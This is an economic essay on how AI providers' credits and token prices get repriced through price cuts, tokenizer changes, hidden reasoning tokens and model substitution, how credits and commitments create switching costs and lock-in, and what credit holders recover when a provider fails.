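The most visible way to reprice a dollar credit is to change the price list. OpenAI did so on July 30, 2026 for two models in its GPT-5.6 family, the generation before GPT-6. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced cuts of 80% for Luna, the cheapest model, and 20% for Terra, the middle one. The price of Sol, the most capable, did not change. Work on Luna and Terra also began to use fewer abstract credits, while ChatGPT subscribers kept the same fees and quotas.

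Price lists can also contain a scheduled increase. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory rate of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which was due to rise to $3 and $15 after August 31, according to Willison. A customer who bought credits in August to spend in the autumn would have had to plan on a third fewer tokens than the introductory rate offered.

Different models and features use up a shared allowance at different rates, called multipliers, so the value of a credit changes whenever a customer moves to something newer. At HeyGen, which makes videos with synthetic presenters, the premium avatar model uses credits nearly seven times as fast as the older one, so an allowance that covers 70 minutes of the older avatars covers about ten minutes of the new ones. At the design service Canva, all AI features share one monthly allowance, and the conversational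 design agent uses it at about a hundred times the rate of the basic tools. Canva also counts failed attempts in full. The data company Clay charged for failures too until March 2026, and industry observers estimated that they took 20 to 30% of a typical team's monthly credits. If a quarter of the credits went on failures, each successful lookup used a third more credits than the rate table listed.

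A new tokenizer, the software that splits text into model tokens, can raise the cost of a task while every published price stays the same. Anthropic changed the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 and said in its announcement that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison ran a long set of instructions through Anthropic's token counter and got 5,039 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7, which is 1.46 times as many. At the unchanged price of $5 per million tokens, the cost of processing that text once rose from 2.5 cents to 3.7 cents.

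OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* uses a much larger sample than one document, because OpenRouter resells access to many companies' models and can compare real traffic. It found 32 to 34% more tokens on prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42 to 45% more on smaller ones, with similar growth in the text the model wrote. The comparison is indirect because it measures each model's count against OpenRouter's own standard count instead of running the same text through both models. Still, both measurements indicate that many customers saw increases near or above the top of Anthropic's range.

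Sonnet 5 combined this with the introductory discount. Anthropic said the new model counted about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text, and its full price per token was the same. Text that cost $3 on the old model would cost about $2.60 (1.3 × $2) during the discount and $3.90 at full price. A customer's bill would therefore fall by 13% on switching and rise by 50% when the discount ended, leaving it 30% higher than before.

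Reasoning tokens add a cost that customers cannot see in the answer. With Sonnet 5, Anthropic also made "adaptive thinking", its name for reasoning that varies with the task, the default. At $15 per million tokens, an 800-token answer costs 1.2 cents, or 6 cents if the model first uses 3,200 tokens for reasoning. The extra reasoning may improve the answer, but a developer who changes only the model's name in a program could pay five times as much for output.

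A provider could also supply a cheaper model or service under the same name. The clearest evidence of this concerns resellers, some of whose services behaved differently from the official models they advertised. Providers do make substitutions openly. When OpenAI replaced its Priority Processing service with Fast mode in July 2026, existing requests for the old service went to the new one automatically. Fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing and costs twice as much. The automatic switch saved customers from rewriting their requests, but it also means that a program can begin buying a different product without any action by its owner.

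Retiring a model removes the customer's last way to avoid the other changes. A developer who dislikes the Opus 4.7 tokenizer can stay with Opus 4.6 as long as Anthropic offers it. Once a provider withdraws a model, its customers have to accept the successor's prices, tokenizer and reasoning behaviour, or go elsewhere and spend their remaining credits on something they did not originally want.

### A worked example

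The report summary from the first section costs 28.8 cents at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It uses 16,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, 3,200 of them for reasoning. The provider then releases a new version at the same prices, with a tokenizer that counts 20% more tokens in the same text.

| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 16,000 | 19,200 |
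| Output tokens, including reasoning | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Cost of input | 12.8 cents | 15.4 cents |
| Cost of output | 16.0 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Total | 28.8 cents | 34.6 cents |
| Summaries from $10 | 34 | 28 |

The cost of a summary rises by 20%, so the balance buys one-sixth less work (1 − 1/1.2 = 16.7%). To offset this, the provider would have to cut its prices by one-sixth, to $6.67 and $33.33. Limits measured in tokens also cover less text. A model that can read a million tokens at once can now take in only as much text as 833,000 of the old tokens.

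A better model could offset the increase by using fewer reasoning tokens. The input and visible answer would cost 19.2 cents under the new tokenizer, so reasoning could cost at most 9.6 cents to keep the total at 28.8. That pays for 2,400 reasoning tokens instead of 3,840, a cut of 37.5%. The customer can find out whether the new model cuts its reasoning that much only by running its own tasks on both versions and comparing the bills.

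### Checking the bill

Customers can check the visible part of a bill fairly easily with the token-counting tools that providers supply. Willison used one to find the Opus 4.7 increase. Customers can use these tools to confirm that the provider applied its own tokenizer correctly, but not that the tokenizer divides text efficiently. A company that charges by the token earns more when the same sentence becomes more tokens, even if it changed its tokenizer for good technical reasons, as Anthropic said it had.

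Charging by the character would remove that incentive. At four characters per token, $8 per million tokens is the same as $2 per million characters. The 16,000-token report has about 64,000 characters and would cost 12.8 cents to read under either tokenizer. The provider would then absorb the extra cost if a tokenizer produced more tokens and keep the savings if it produced fewer. Character pricing would not help with reasoning, however, because customers cannot count characters they never see.

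Suppose a provider overstated the reasoning in the original summary by a quarter, reporting 4,000 tokens instead of 3,200. The bill would rise by 3.2 cents, or 11%, and the customer could not tell from the answer. The customer's only protection against such an overcharge is the provider's honesty and its fear of exposure. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) describes recent research on the incentives that tokenizers create and on accounting for invisible reasoning tokens. It lists transparent token accounting and verifiable inference (ways to prove which computation a provider ran) as unsolved problems.

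Their own argument is about cost. They propose a "trilemma" in which a system cannot value tokens one by one, answer in real time and allocate its computing optimally all at once. Valuing a token exactly means running the request again without it to see how the result changes. For the report summary, that would take 16,000 extra runs for the input alone. At 28.8 cents each, without caching, those runs would cost about $4,600 to divide up a bill of less than 30 cents. Practical systems have to estimate instead, which helps explain why providers charge for the number of tokens and not for their usefulness, and why an audit has to be much cheaper than the work it checks.

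Tests for a substituted model can be inexpensive because they need only the model's answers. Suppose the genuine model gets 70% of a set of hard questions right and a cheaper one gets 50%. A customer sends 100 of these questions and suspects substitution if 61 or fewer answers are correct. The genuine model would fail this test about 3% of the time by chance, and the cheaper one would fail about 99% of the time. But if the seller uses the cheaper model for only half of the requests, the expected score is 60, and the test detects the substitution only about 62% of the time. A seller who switched models less often, or only when the difference between them was small, would be even harder to catch.

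The customer also needs to know what the genuine model scores. A customer who suspects a reseller can get that score by sending the same questions to the official service. If the suspect is the provider itself, there is no official version to compare with, so the customer needs results saved from an earlier date.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told an investor conference in September 2026 that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Clay does this in a limited way by not charging for lookups that return no result. Under Friar's proposal, customers would no longer care how a tokenizer split their text, but they would have to agree with the provider on what counts as completed, and the provider could still raise the price.

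### People who chase the points

Repricing is easier when customers watch the balance instead of what it buys. When effort earns points that can be exchanged for rewards, people tend to pursue the points, even when that gets them a worse reward. Psychologists call this medium maximization. According to The Pricing Conundrum's summary of the original experiments, participants reliably chose the option that earned more points over the one with the better prize. An airline loyalty member who takes an indirect flight to earn extra miles she will never use makes the same mistake.

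A related finding is that large numbers impress people. Getting 2,000 credits for $9.99 sounds more generous than getting ten dollars of usage. A five-credit task, which costs 2.5 cents at that rate, sounds almost free. If the issuer doubles the charge to ten credits, the customer still sees 2,000 credits at the start of each month.

Windsurf's experience suggests that AI customers behave this way too. When it stopped charging one credit per prompt, the company said that the system had made users "scared of asking quick questions". Many packed several requests into one prompt to save credits, although they would have worked better by going back and forth with the assistant. Windsurf was justifying its pricing change, but users had an obvious reason to act as it described.

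Engineers who practiced "tokenmaxxing" made the opposite mistake, using as many tokens as possible because their employers counted them. Prepayment can also push people either way. Studies of gift cards find that people spend more freely once the money has left their account, while skiers who bought multi-day passes skied on fewer of the days they had paid for. The research gives good reason to expect that credits will distort how people use AI, but not enough to predict whether they will use too much or too little.

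Customers resent a devaluation once they notice it. Research on loyalty programmes finds that people regard points as their property, so they feel a cut in value as a loss rather than a price change. They also tend to accept price increases they can attribute to the seller's costs and to punish those that look hidden or opportunistic. This gives an issuer a reason to announce changes openly, as GitHub did, if unhappy customers can go elsewhere.

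### When repricing favours the holder

So far, the biggest changes in AI prices have been cuts. On July 30, 2026, Luna's price fell from about $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens to $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, still lists the lower input price. With the token counts from the worked example, a $10 balance would have paid for 250 summaries on Luna before the cut and 1,250 after it. On Terra, it would have paid for 100 before and 125 after.

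The price of a given level of ability has fallen faster than any one price list shows, because new cheap models match older expensive ones. OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. OpenAI made this comparison itself, but even if the true figure were 20%, the saving would be far larger than the roughly 30% that Anthropic's new tokenizers cost customers.

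Spending data show a similar trend. Ramp, which makes software for managing business spending, calculates what its US customers actually pay per million tokens. Roytburg reports that the average fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Some of that drop came from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. A firm that moved half of its work from a $1 model to a 40-cent one would see its average fall by 30% even if no prices changed. Among Ramp's customers, the share of usage on the most advanced models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

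Holders of dollar credits gain from these cuts, but so do people who kept their dollars. A customer with $1,000 in the bank on July 29 could buy the same Luna service on July 30 as a customer with $1,000 of OpenAI credits. The customer with cash could also have gone to a cheaper rival. Between August 1 and early September, Ramp's average price fell by 38% for OpenAI and by 22% for Anthropic. By early September, a customer holding Anthropic credits got 28% more Anthropic tokens per dollar, while one free to start buying from OpenAI could get 61% more OpenAI tokens per dollar than on August 1. Falling prices are therefore a reason to buy credits late and in small amounts.

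When an issuer's costs fall, holders of abstract credits gain only if the issuer passes the saving on. OpenAI did so in July when it lowered the number of credits that Luna and Terra use, but subscribers had no contractual right to the reduction. An issuer that kept its credit rates unchanged while its costs fell would devalue credits relative to cash.

Competition seems to have driven much of the July cut. OpenAI credited greater efficiency, citing a 20% reduction in the cost of serving its models and a gain of more than 15% in how efficiently they generate tokens. Together these would lower costs by about 30%, well short of the 80% price cut. Efficiencies that OpenAI did not quantify may account for some of the rest, and lower profit margins for some. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers had become more interested in price and that cheap Chinese models were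 putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI did not cut the price of Sol, which had fewer rivals.

Anthropic charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI throughout 2026, according to Ramp's figures, and from June its average price stayed close to 90 cents while OpenAI's kept falling. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, takes this as a sign that Anthropic probably has some pricing power, although he thinks that power is weakening as OpenAI wins a larger share of tokens.

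## How credits create lock-in, and how much

A customer's switching cost is whatever the customer loses or must spend to move to another provider. A customer is locked in when this cost exceeds the gain from moving, and a provider can keep its prices above its rivals' only while its customers are locked in. An unspent credit balance is the most visible switching cost in AI, but it is usually one of the smallest.

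### Three costs of leaving

A company that wants to change AI providers may face three separate costs:

- Unspent balance: providers rarely refund credits, so a company that leaves at once loses whatever remains.
- Technical and learning costs: engineers have to adapt and retest software built around one provider's models, and staff have to learn the habits of a new one.
- Spending commitments: a company that has promised a minimum spend owes it whether or not it uses the service.

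Switching providers takes technical work. Providers use different formats for tool calls, the messages with which a model asks a program to look something up or run code, so a developer who moves has to write an adapter. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, reduces this work, although He and colleagues point out that applications built on it still handle logins and model choice in their own ways. Memories and searchable document collections hosted by the provider are harder to move. As customers store more of them, switching can become more difficult even while token prices fall.

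Moving a long conversation to another service also means losing the cache. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured the difference using a small open model on a laptop graphics card. Processing 65,536 tokens from scratch took 48 seconds, while reusing them from the cache took 0.2 seconds, a 237-fold difference. The gap in commercial prices is smaller. At $8 per million tokens for new input and 40 cents for cached input, a conversation of 200,000 tokens costs 8 cents to reread on the old service and $1.60 to load into a new one that charges the same. A company with 1,000 such conversations in progress would pay a one-time extra $1,520, which it could avoid by finishing those conversations on the old service.

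### Cheap first, expensive later

The economist Paul Klemperer developed the standard theory of switching costs in the 1980s. Suppose two providers can each serve a customer for $100 a year, and changing provider costs the customer $30. In the second year, the current provider can charge up to $130 before the customer leaves, because the rival can't go below $100. Both providers know this in the first year, so they compete for the customer by cutting the price to as little as $70. Leaving interest aside, the prices are

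first year = cost − switching cost = $70

second year = cost + switching cost = $130

The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free. In this simplest case, the early discount fully offsets the later overcharge.

Klemperer's 2005 survey, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains why customers seldom do so well. The argument depends on providers competing hard for new customers and being unable to commit to future prices. But a provider that sells nothing this year can still win some of its rivals' less attached customers next year, so it has less reason to compete now. Customers who expect prices to rise also respond less to an opening discount. If the two providers cut the first-year price only to $85, the customer pays $215 in total. Klemperer's original article, *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, shows that prices may even be higher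 in both periods than without switching costs.

The pattern of low initial prices and later increases is clearest when sellers can charge new and existing customers different prices. A public price list prevents this, because an increase for existing customers also deters new ones. Promotional credits let a provider charge different prices despite a public list, for example by giving a start-up a year of free service and charging it the list price afterwards. Negotiated contracts with large companies also let a provider set separate prices.

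AI customers in general have not yet reached the expensive period. Prices fell through 2026, and the market's rapid growth may be one reason. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. In a market growing that fast, a provider that overcharged last year's customers would lose far more in new spending than it gained. Overcharging becomes more attractive if growth slows. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October, a pace of about 22% a year.

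Klemperer also describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which the firm with the most existing customers charges more and gradually loses share to smaller rivals. Anthropic's higher prices and OpenAI's recent gains in tokens fit this description, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic sold better models for some kinds of work and OpenAI caught up.

### Why a balance binds weakly

A company can avoid losing its remaining credits by spending them before it switches providers. Suppose it has $4,000 of credits left and uses $2,000 of service a month. A rival offers the same service for $1,500 a month, and switching would cost $3,000 in engineering work.

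| What the company does | Cash spent over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Stays with its provider | $20,000 |
| Moves today and abandons the balance | $21,000 |
| Spends the balance, then moves after two months | $18,000 |

Abandoning $4,000 would make moving today more expensive than staying all year. Waiting two months solves that problem, and the company ends the year $2,000 ahead. If it had held $4,000 in the bank instead of in credits, it could have moved at once and saved another $1,000. That is the whole cost of the balance:

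cost of waiting = unspent balance × rival's discount = $4,000 × 25% = $1,000

The speed of spending does not change the total cost of waiting, as long as the credits do not expire first. A company that used $1,000 a month would wait twice as long but lose half as much each month. The migration work costs three times as much as the wait, and the company needs six months of savings to recover that cost.

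Automatic reloading changes the result only if nobody turns it off. If the provider adds another $4,000 each time the balance runs out, the company never reaches a point where it can leave without losing credit, and every reload delays another $1,000 of savings. Forgetting to turn it off for six months would cost $3,000, as much as the migration.

A commitment works like a much larger balance. If the company has promised to spend $2,000 a month for ten more months, it owes $20,000, and waiting costs $20,000 × 25% = $5,000. The company presumably got something in return, but if that was a price 10% below list, the discount is worth about $2,200 over the ten months, less than half of what it loses by being unable to move. A company that expects prices to keep falling should therefore want a large discount for a long commitment.

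Free grants create a different problem, because no rival can charge less than nothing. Suppose the company receives a $24,000 grant that covers its $2,000 monthly bill for a year. A rival would charge $18,000 for the same work, so the grant initially acts as an $18,000 switching cost, which shrinks by $1,500 a month until it disappears. The grant's lasting effect comes from the technical switching costs that grow as the company keeps building on the provider's tools. If the cost of migration rises from $3,000 to $15,000 during the year, recovering it from savings of $500 a month would take two and a half years.

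Rivals can use credits to undo this lock-in. In the original example, $3,000 of free service from a rival would cover the company's entire migration cost.

### Evidence from golf and airlines

Reward programmes could lock customers in by giving someone close to a free coffee a reason not to go elsewhere. Viard and Hartmann (2007) tested this in *Do Frequency Reward Programs Create Switching Costs?* on 531 golfers at a municipal course in southern California. After ten paid rounds, a golfer received a free weekday round, normally worth $16.50. They measured the switching cost as how much more incentive a golfer had to play another round after earning some credits than at the start.

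For regular players, the extra incentive was close to zero. Someone who plays every week will soon earn the reward, so the first credit is worth almost as much to them as the ninth. For them, the programme was in effect a discount of just under $1.65 on every round. The most frequent quarter of golfers bought more than two-thirds of the rounds and earned over 80% of the rewards, but they were barely locked in.

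Viard and Hartmann estimate that, in a version of the programme without deadlines, an occasional golfer near the bottom of the range would value the first credit at 70 cents and the ninth at $1.29, a switching cost of 59 cents. The real programme cancelled credits if a golfer failed to renew after a year, and this deadline raised the highest switching cost to just over $2. But few golfers reached that point. Of the 531, 331 never earned a reward, and those 331 played fewer than four rounds on average.

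This was one course with prices set by local government, but the reasoning applies to AI balances. A company that uses up its credits every month is hardly bound by them, while a small customer with credits about to expire has a strong reason to stay until they are gone. *Profitability of Frequency Reward Programs* (Li and Viard, 2017) reaches a related theoretical result. A monopolist earns less from a simple buy-one-get-one-free programme than from charging everyone a single price, and such programmes do better only under specific conditions.

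Airline programmes seem to create stronger lock-in. Mara Lederman found in 2007 that when an airline improved its frequent-flyer programme, demand rose on routes from the airports where it was dominant. Elite status is part of the reason. Members fly more just before the end of the year to reach a higher tier, and also fly more once they reach it. A traveller who splits her flights between two airlines may miss Gold status on both, whereas a golfer who splits 20 rounds between two courses still earns a free round at each.

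Volume discounts can also lock in heavy users of AI, and can do so far more firmly than a prepaid balance. Suppose a provider takes 10% off a customer's whole bill once its annual usage reaches $1 million at list prices. A company using $1.2 million pays $1.08 million. If it moves $300,000 of that work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays the full $900,000 for what remains. The rival would have to charge less than $180,000 for the work it takes over, 40% below the first provider's list price, for the move to save money.

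### How often AI customers move

Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) found that only 11% of teams had changed AI providers in the past year. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a study of companies that use several AI suppliers, another 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Taken alone, these figures suggest strong lock-in.

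But companies also add providers while keeping their old one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that the share using at least three model families rose from 68% to 81% over roughly the same period. JPMorgan built its internal AI service, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could switch between outside models. Its chief data officer said the aim was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". A bank with such a system can move most of its spending to another provider without being counted in the 11%.

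Spending data show the same overlap. Kharazian reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the US businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI from any provider. The first two figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both companies, or at least half of those that paid for AI. SpaceXAI, a newer competitor, reached 6.3%, up from 4.1% a month earlier.

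Individuals also spread their use across services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chat assistants, found that active users had an average of 2.83 services. Only 170 people answered this part, but the result suggests that keeping a second assistant costs little.

Replacing a model inside a working product is much harder. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year. Among that group, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% said the switch was close to a simple change of settings.

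Three weeks of work by an engineer on $300,000 a year costs about $17,000 in salary. By switching to a rival that charged 25% less, a company would recover that within a year only if it had been spending at least $69,000 a year on the system. The survey counted upgrades within one provider as well as moves between providers, so some of this work would have been necessary without a change of provider. If the old provider's next model needs two weeks of adaptation and a rival's needs three, leaving adds one week of work.

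The burden therefore depends on how much a company spends. Kharazian estimates that the median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. At those rates, a company with 100 employees would spend about $20,000 or $12.2 million a year. Saving 25% would be worth about $4,900 to the median company, less than the cost of a few weeks of engineering. Many such companies buy only subscriptions, though, which they can replace with little or no engineering. The heavy spender would save about $3 million, enough to pay ten engineers for a year. The top 1% also supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, so the providers' most important customers have the most reason to move.

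Lock-in cannot explain all the loyalty in this market. OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models from a single account, which removes the problem of a stranded balance and most of the technical work of switching. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter's traffic from January to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 against $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%), yet more people used Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of the previous Claude model fell, while usage of rival models did not obviously change. Fradkin suggests that the benchmark may have missed differences in quality, or that developers had built their coding tools around Claude.

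Later data from the same marketplace show a similar pattern. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites figures for May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost 23 cents per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Customers who could switch easily were still paying about eight times as much for the remaining 10% of performance. Some do leave when the price gap is large enough. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

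### Who leads, and whether customers can leave

No single figure shows which provider leads the market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, counts spending on APIs. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked companies which provider's tools they mainly used to run AI agents. An earlier survey by the investment firm a16z, summarised in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, asked 100 technology chiefs at large companies how they expected to divide their spending in 2026.

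| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| US businesses on Ramp that pay the provider, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Main platform for running agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Spending that technology chiefs expected for 2026 (EMARKETER) | 18% | 53% | 18% |

The last row shows that customers can badly misjudge which suppliers they will use, although the a16z and Menlo samples differ. Agent platforms can lock customers in by holding their tools, memory and working processes. Anthropic receives the most API spending in Menlo's figures, but only 18 of the 162 companies in Marshall's survey named its platform as their main one. Many customers apparently run its models on other companies' systems, which makes the models easier to replace.

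Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, but its customers may not have left in large numbers. If API spending grew as fast as business AI spending as a whole, by a factor of about 5.4, Google's API sales would have more than doubled even as its share fell. Market shares in a fast-growing market mostly reflect where new money goes, so they are weak evidence of whether old customers can leave.

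Anthropic's own filing is more direct evidence that lock-in is weak. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company also warned investors that it has to keep expanding to pay for the computing it has ordered, a warning it would have little reason to give if its customers were firmly locked in. It is trying to change this by moving towards multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

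### Tokens for equity

In May 2026 OpenAI tried a more ambitious use of credits. At an event held by Y Combinator, a programme that invests in new companies in batches, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered every start-up in the current batch $2 million of tokens in exchange for a stake in the start-up (Bort 2026, *Sam Altman makes ‘mic drop’ offer to every Y Combinator startup*, TechCrunch).

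The Daily Star's *Altman offers $2 million in AI credits to Y Combinator startups* sets out the terms. About 169 start-ups were eligible. OpenAI would receive its shares through an uncapped SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. An investor who signs one provides the money now and receives shares later, at the price other investors pay in the next formal funding round. "Uncapped" means that the agreement puts no upper limit on that price. The size of OpenAI's stake would therefore depend on how well the start-up did:

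stake ≈ $2 million ÷ the start-up's valuation at the next round

OpenAI would get about 10% of a start-up valued at $20 million, 5% at $40 million, and 2% at $100 million. One Y Combinator partner described the deal as $800 million of computing for roughly 2% of the companies, according to The State of AI's *Sam Altman Just Funneled Tokenmaxxing Into the Startup Pipeline*. That total would cover 400 start-ups, not 169, possibly because the offer applied to both the spring and summer batches, as Konduparty (2026) reports.

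The grants cost OpenAI much less than their face value. If its computing costs were similar to Anthropic's 15 cents per dollar of sales, $2 million of tokens would cost $300,000 to supply, and 169 grants would cost about $51 million instead of $338 million. The Daily Star adds that falling computing costs would make the grants cheaper still, but that is true only if OpenAI's prices fall more slowly than its costs. When OpenAI cuts a price by 80%, as it did with Luna, a start-up can get five times as many tokens for the same credit.

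The value of the credits to a start-up depends on how much of the service it would have bought anyway. A start-up that needed $600,000 of OpenAI's service would give up $2 million worth of shares for it, and would do better to sell $600,000 of shares for cash and choose its own supplier. Y Combinator already takes 7% of each company for its initial investment, so critics worried about how much equity would remain for later investors and early employees.

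Expiry could reduce the grant's value further. Under OpenAI's ordinary terms, credits last one year unless OpenAI specifies otherwise. If that limit applied, a start-up would have to use about $167,000 a month to spend the whole grant. For a team of five, that is about $33,000 a month per person, more than three times what the most AI-intensive 1% of businesses on Ramp typically spend per employee. Altman presented the offer as an experiment with "tokenmaxxing" start-ups, small teams that spend heavily on AI instead of hiring. A team like that might use all the credits, but an ordinary one would probably let many of them expire.

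Jason Calacanis, an investor in young companies, warned that OpenAI could see what the start-ups were building and copy the best ideas. Any company that uses OpenAI's API takes this risk, including those that pay cash, but the grant gives founders a reason to send more of their work through it. Supporters replied that AI bills use up much of a young company's money, and that the grant would give founders more time to develop a product before raising more.

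During the grant, a start-up has almost no financial reason to pay for another provider's model. Suppose it uses $100,000 of service a month. A rival that charged 40% less would still cost it $60,000 a month in cash, while credits cover OpenAI's service. Once the credits run out, moving would save the start-up $40,000 a month, so it could recover a $240,000 migration cost in six months. OpenAI could then keep this customer only if the product had become very expensive to move or OpenAI's models were worth the higher price. Founders can limit the risk of an expensive move by keeping their tools and stored data independent of OpenAI from the beginning.

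### Cloud credits and the rules on leaving

Konduparty reports that people online compared the offer to the cloud credits that Amazon and Google have long used to attract start-ups. Regulators have studied those markets, and their responses show which switching costs the law can reduce.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The AI companies had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could raise the AI companies' contractual and technical switching costs, but the report created no new rules. OpenAI's offer to start-ups goes further by giving them credits instead of cash.

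Britain's Competition and Markets Authority completed its investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, compared with 11% of AI teams in Menlo's survey. It attributed this to technical barriers and the fees that cloud companies charge for moving data out, and it did not find that discounts for committed spending were harming competition. The investigators recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers over digital markets against Amazon and Microsoft, but their decision did not order either company to change anything.

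A French law passed in May 2024 limits free cloud credits for businesses to one year, including renewals, and bans providers from making them conditional on exclusivity. If a French court treated access to an AI model as a cloud service, the law would prevent a provider from extending a grant year after year while the customer's technical costs grew. A $2 million grant that expired after twelve months could still be legal, because the law doesn't limit the size of a credit.

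Under the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud customers can leave with no more than two months' notice, and from January 12, 2027 providers may not charge them for switching, including for transferring their data out. Providers may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and customers still have to do the engineering work of moving. If $300 of the $3,000 migration in the earlier example were data charges, the company would still spend $2,700 on engineering.

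## When the issuer fails, closes the scheme or runs short of capacity

A customer that has built its work around one provider needs that provider to stay in business and keep its machines available. If the provider goes bankrupt, customers may lose their balances. A solvent provider could also close its credit scheme or lack the capacity to meet demand. When a free bank failed, noteholders had a claim on the bonds it had deposited with the state. No such bonds back AI credits, so their holders depend on bankruptcy law and on the decisions of administrators, buyers and card companies.

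### Where a credit holder ranks

When a company fails, whoever winds it up sells the assets and pays creditors in an order fixed by law. Secured lenders, who have a legal claim on particular assets, generally come first. Bankruptcy costs and certain favoured groups, such as employees, also come ahead of ordinary creditors. Everyone else is an unsecured creditor and shares what is left in proportion to their claim. *Consumer Prepayments on Retailer Insolvency* (2016), from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, puts customers who paid in advance in this last group, along with landlords and trade suppliers.

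Suppose an AI provider fails and its assets sell for $300 million.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Proceeds from the assets | $300 million |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | −$20 million |
| Secured lenders | −$240 million |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $40 million |
| Claims of cloud and chip suppliers | $1,900 million |
| Claims of customers with unspent credits | $100 million |
| Payment per dollar of claim | 2 cents |

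A customer with $10,000 of credits would get $200. Real payments can be smaller. When the British retailer JJB Sports failed, unsecured creditors received 0.34 pence in the pound, so a customer with a £100 claim would have got 34 pence.

The customer might have to argue even for that. OpenAI and Anthropic sell credits as non-refundable, so the provider's other creditors could argue that an unspent credit is not a claim to money. The customer would reply that the provider broke its contract by failing to supply the service. A customer with promotional credits would have a weaker case because they paid nothing for them.

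### Why voucher holders often did better

Customers can still recover their money if someone decides to honour the units. The Law Commission examined 20 large retailers that failed between 2008 and 2014, and gift vouchers were an issue at 15 of them.

| What happened to the vouchers | Retailers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at full value | 7 | HMV, with £6.5 million in circulation |
| Accepted as part payment | 2 | Borders, where customers had to spend twice the voucher's value |
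| Refused | 6 | Zavvi, with £4.1 million in circulation |

The six refusals cost consumers over £7 million in total, although they might never have spent some of those vouchers. Most individual losses were small, averaging £8.12 at Zavvi. Zavvi's directors had put the money from new voucher sales into a trust a month before the company failed. Customers who claimed on the trust got a full refund, because the money in it belonged to them and not to the company.

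In Britain an administrator, the outsider who runs an insolvent company, must act for the creditors as a whole and may not favour customers. The administrator can therefore honour vouchers only if doing so brings in more money for the creditors. It can help to preserve a brand that a buyer will pay for, and customers with vouchers often spend extra in the shop. HMV's administrators first refused vouchers, then accepted them after a public outcry. But honouring vouchers uses up stock and creates a tax bill. When a customer spends a £100 voucher on a £100 item, the administrator owes £16.67 in VAT.

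Honouring AI credits could be much cheaper. At Anthropic's rate of 15 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, $100 million of credits would cost about $15 million to serve, which a buyer might pay to keep the customers. But the failed company would still need its cloud suppliers to keep the machines running, and suppliers often refuse to deal with a company until it pays what it owes them. A buyer might also refuse. Sports Direct planned to absorb JJB into its own brand and refused JJB's vouchers, and a rival that bought a failed AI provider for its models or engineers would have just as little reason to honour its credits.

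Customers who pay by card have another way to recover their money. If the seller fails to deliver, the bank that issued the card can often refund the payment and reclaim it from the bank that processes the seller's card sales, a procedure called chargeback. When the furniture chain MFI collapsed, its customers had paid over £27.3 million in deposits. Card issuers refunded £19.3 million, while customers who had paid in cash lost about £8.5 million.

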